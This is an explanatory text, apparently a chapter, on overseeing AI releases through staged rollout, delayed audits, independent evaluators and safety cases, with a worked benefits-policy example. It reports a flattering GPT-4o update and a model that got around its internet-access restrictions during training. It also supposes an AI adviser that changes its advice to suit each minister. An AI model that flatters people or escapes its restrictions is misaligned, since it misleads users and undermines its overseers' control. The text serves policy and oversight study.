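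ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI released the GPT-4o update. Limiting the update to 1% of them would have exposed about 5 million people while the company watched for problems. But users in the earlier trial had liked the flattering model, so a smaller release would have helped only if OpenAI had looked for something other than users' approval. Rare harms are also harder to detect in a small release. A serious harm that affects one user in a million would affect about 500 people in the full release but only about five in the 1% release.

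Restoring an old model doesn't undo what the new one has done. A user who stopped taking medicine on a chatbot's advice may already be ill, and an agent may have copied private data. A quick alarm helps only if someone acts on it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how, on 20 September, another OpenAI model got around restrictions on its internet access during training. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for roughly another two and a half hours.

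Staged release works best for detecting harms that appear within the length of a stage. If the tutoring system from the earlier example weakens learning over a year, a two-week stage will look like a success. Waiting a year between stages would reveal more, but if the tutor is good, it would also delay the benefit for every pupil outside the first group.

### Auditing outcomes months later

An auditor can assess delayed consequences by following up with people after those consequences have appeared. She needs a comparison group of people who did not use the system, and a record of what users wanted before they started using it. A surrogate measure may give an earlier estimate, but she can use the audit to check how well it predicted the long-run outcomes.

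Such audits often need to be large. Suppose 10% of people normally fall behind on their rent within six months, and a chatbot's financial advice raises the figure to 11%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 15,000 people who get the advice and as many who don't. A company with hundreds of millions of users can manage this, but a town that buys an AI adviser for its residents probably can't.

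The audit may also finish after the company has replaced the model. Only 75 days passed between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so a six-month audit of the first would have ended after the second was in use. The results would still help the company decide how to train later models, such as whether to keep using thumbs-up ratings. To protect current users, the company would also need quicker checks.

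### Giving independent evaluators the power to stop a release

A company that profits from a launch may give too little weight to doubts about it. Independent evaluators with the power to stop the launch can reduce this conflict of interest, though they still need good evidence. GPT-6 Astra's system card includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Such tests can reveal problems, but they don't by themselves give the testers any say in the release.

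In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for third-party evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Evaluators inside a company can see failed tests and earlier versions that an outside tester might never hear about. But unless the evaluators can also stop a launch, managers can overrule them, as OpenAI overruled its own testers in April 2025.

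A court could impose a stronger requirement by barring a developer from deploying new models without external safety verification. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Florida's attorney general has asked a court to impose this restriction on OpenAI.

A veto over release cannot prevent harm during training, such as the incident on 20 September. OpenAI has proposed safety cases before training runs. A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe under stated conditions. For a training run, it might explain how the developer will keep the system off the internet, who will watch it and how quickly they can stop it. An evaluator could check each claim before training starts. Like other process-based oversight, this depends on whether the evaluator can recognise a bad argument.

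Independent evaluators will sometimes block a useful system, and a company may choose evaluators who rarely block any system. A regulator could reduce that second risk by choosing and paying the evaluators itself. It could also require them to publish their reasons, so that others can compare their decisions with what happened later.

### An AI adviser on benefits policy

Suppose a government wants more unemployed people to find lasting work and fewer people to live in poverty. It asks an AI system how to reform unemployment benefit. The system recommends cutting payments after six months and requiring claimants to report their job applications every week. It predicts that the number of claimants will fall by at least 10% within a year.

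On day 1, an overseer can repeat the calculations, read the studies the system cites and check its logs to see whether it did the analysis it describes. She can work out what the reform would mean for a few typical households, such as a single parent with high rent. She can ask a second system to argue against the plan. She can also ask the first system the original question again on behalf of ministers from different parties. If the advice changes to suit each minister's known opinions, the system is probably flattering them. She should also write down the government's aims and the system's predictions, so that nobody can revise them later.

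The government introduces the new rules in half its job centres, chosen at random, and follows 10,000 claimants under each set of rules. After a year, it gets these results.

| Claimants after a year | New rules | Old rules |
|---|---|---|
| Still on benefit | 6,000 | 7,000 |
| Left benefit and in work | 2,300 | 2,200 |
| Left benefit and not in work | 1,700 | 800 |

The new rules leave 14% fewer people on benefit, as the system predicted. But only 100 more people have left and are in work, while 900 more have left without work. Some of those 900 may have retired or moved in with a partner, and others may have lost their payments because they couldn't manage the weekly reports. The overseer has to find them and ask why they left, which is expensive because they no longer appear in the benefit records.

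Some effects take much longer to appear. If half the job centres keep the old rules, researchers can compare how children in the two groups do at school ten years later. But that means treating similar families differently for a decade. If the government extends the reform to everyone after the first year, researchers can no longer make that comparison.

The overseer will never see how the whole country would have developed under the policy the government rejected. The trial can't fully show this, because employers may change wages and jobs once a reform covers everyone. More data also can't settle whether lower taxes justify greater hardship for some families. Elected ministers have to make that choice and defend it, although the system can set out the likely consequences of each option.

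The AI Act's high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide whether individuals qualify for benefits. It probably doesn't include a system that only advises ministers on the rules that apply to everyone, even though its advice could affect far more people. A government that wants such a system checked would therefore have to require the checks itself.

Ministers who rely on the system for years may also come to judge policies by the figures it reports most often. If they later ask whether the reform succeeded, the overseer should compare the results with the aims she recorded on day 1 and have people who did not use the system review her conclusion.
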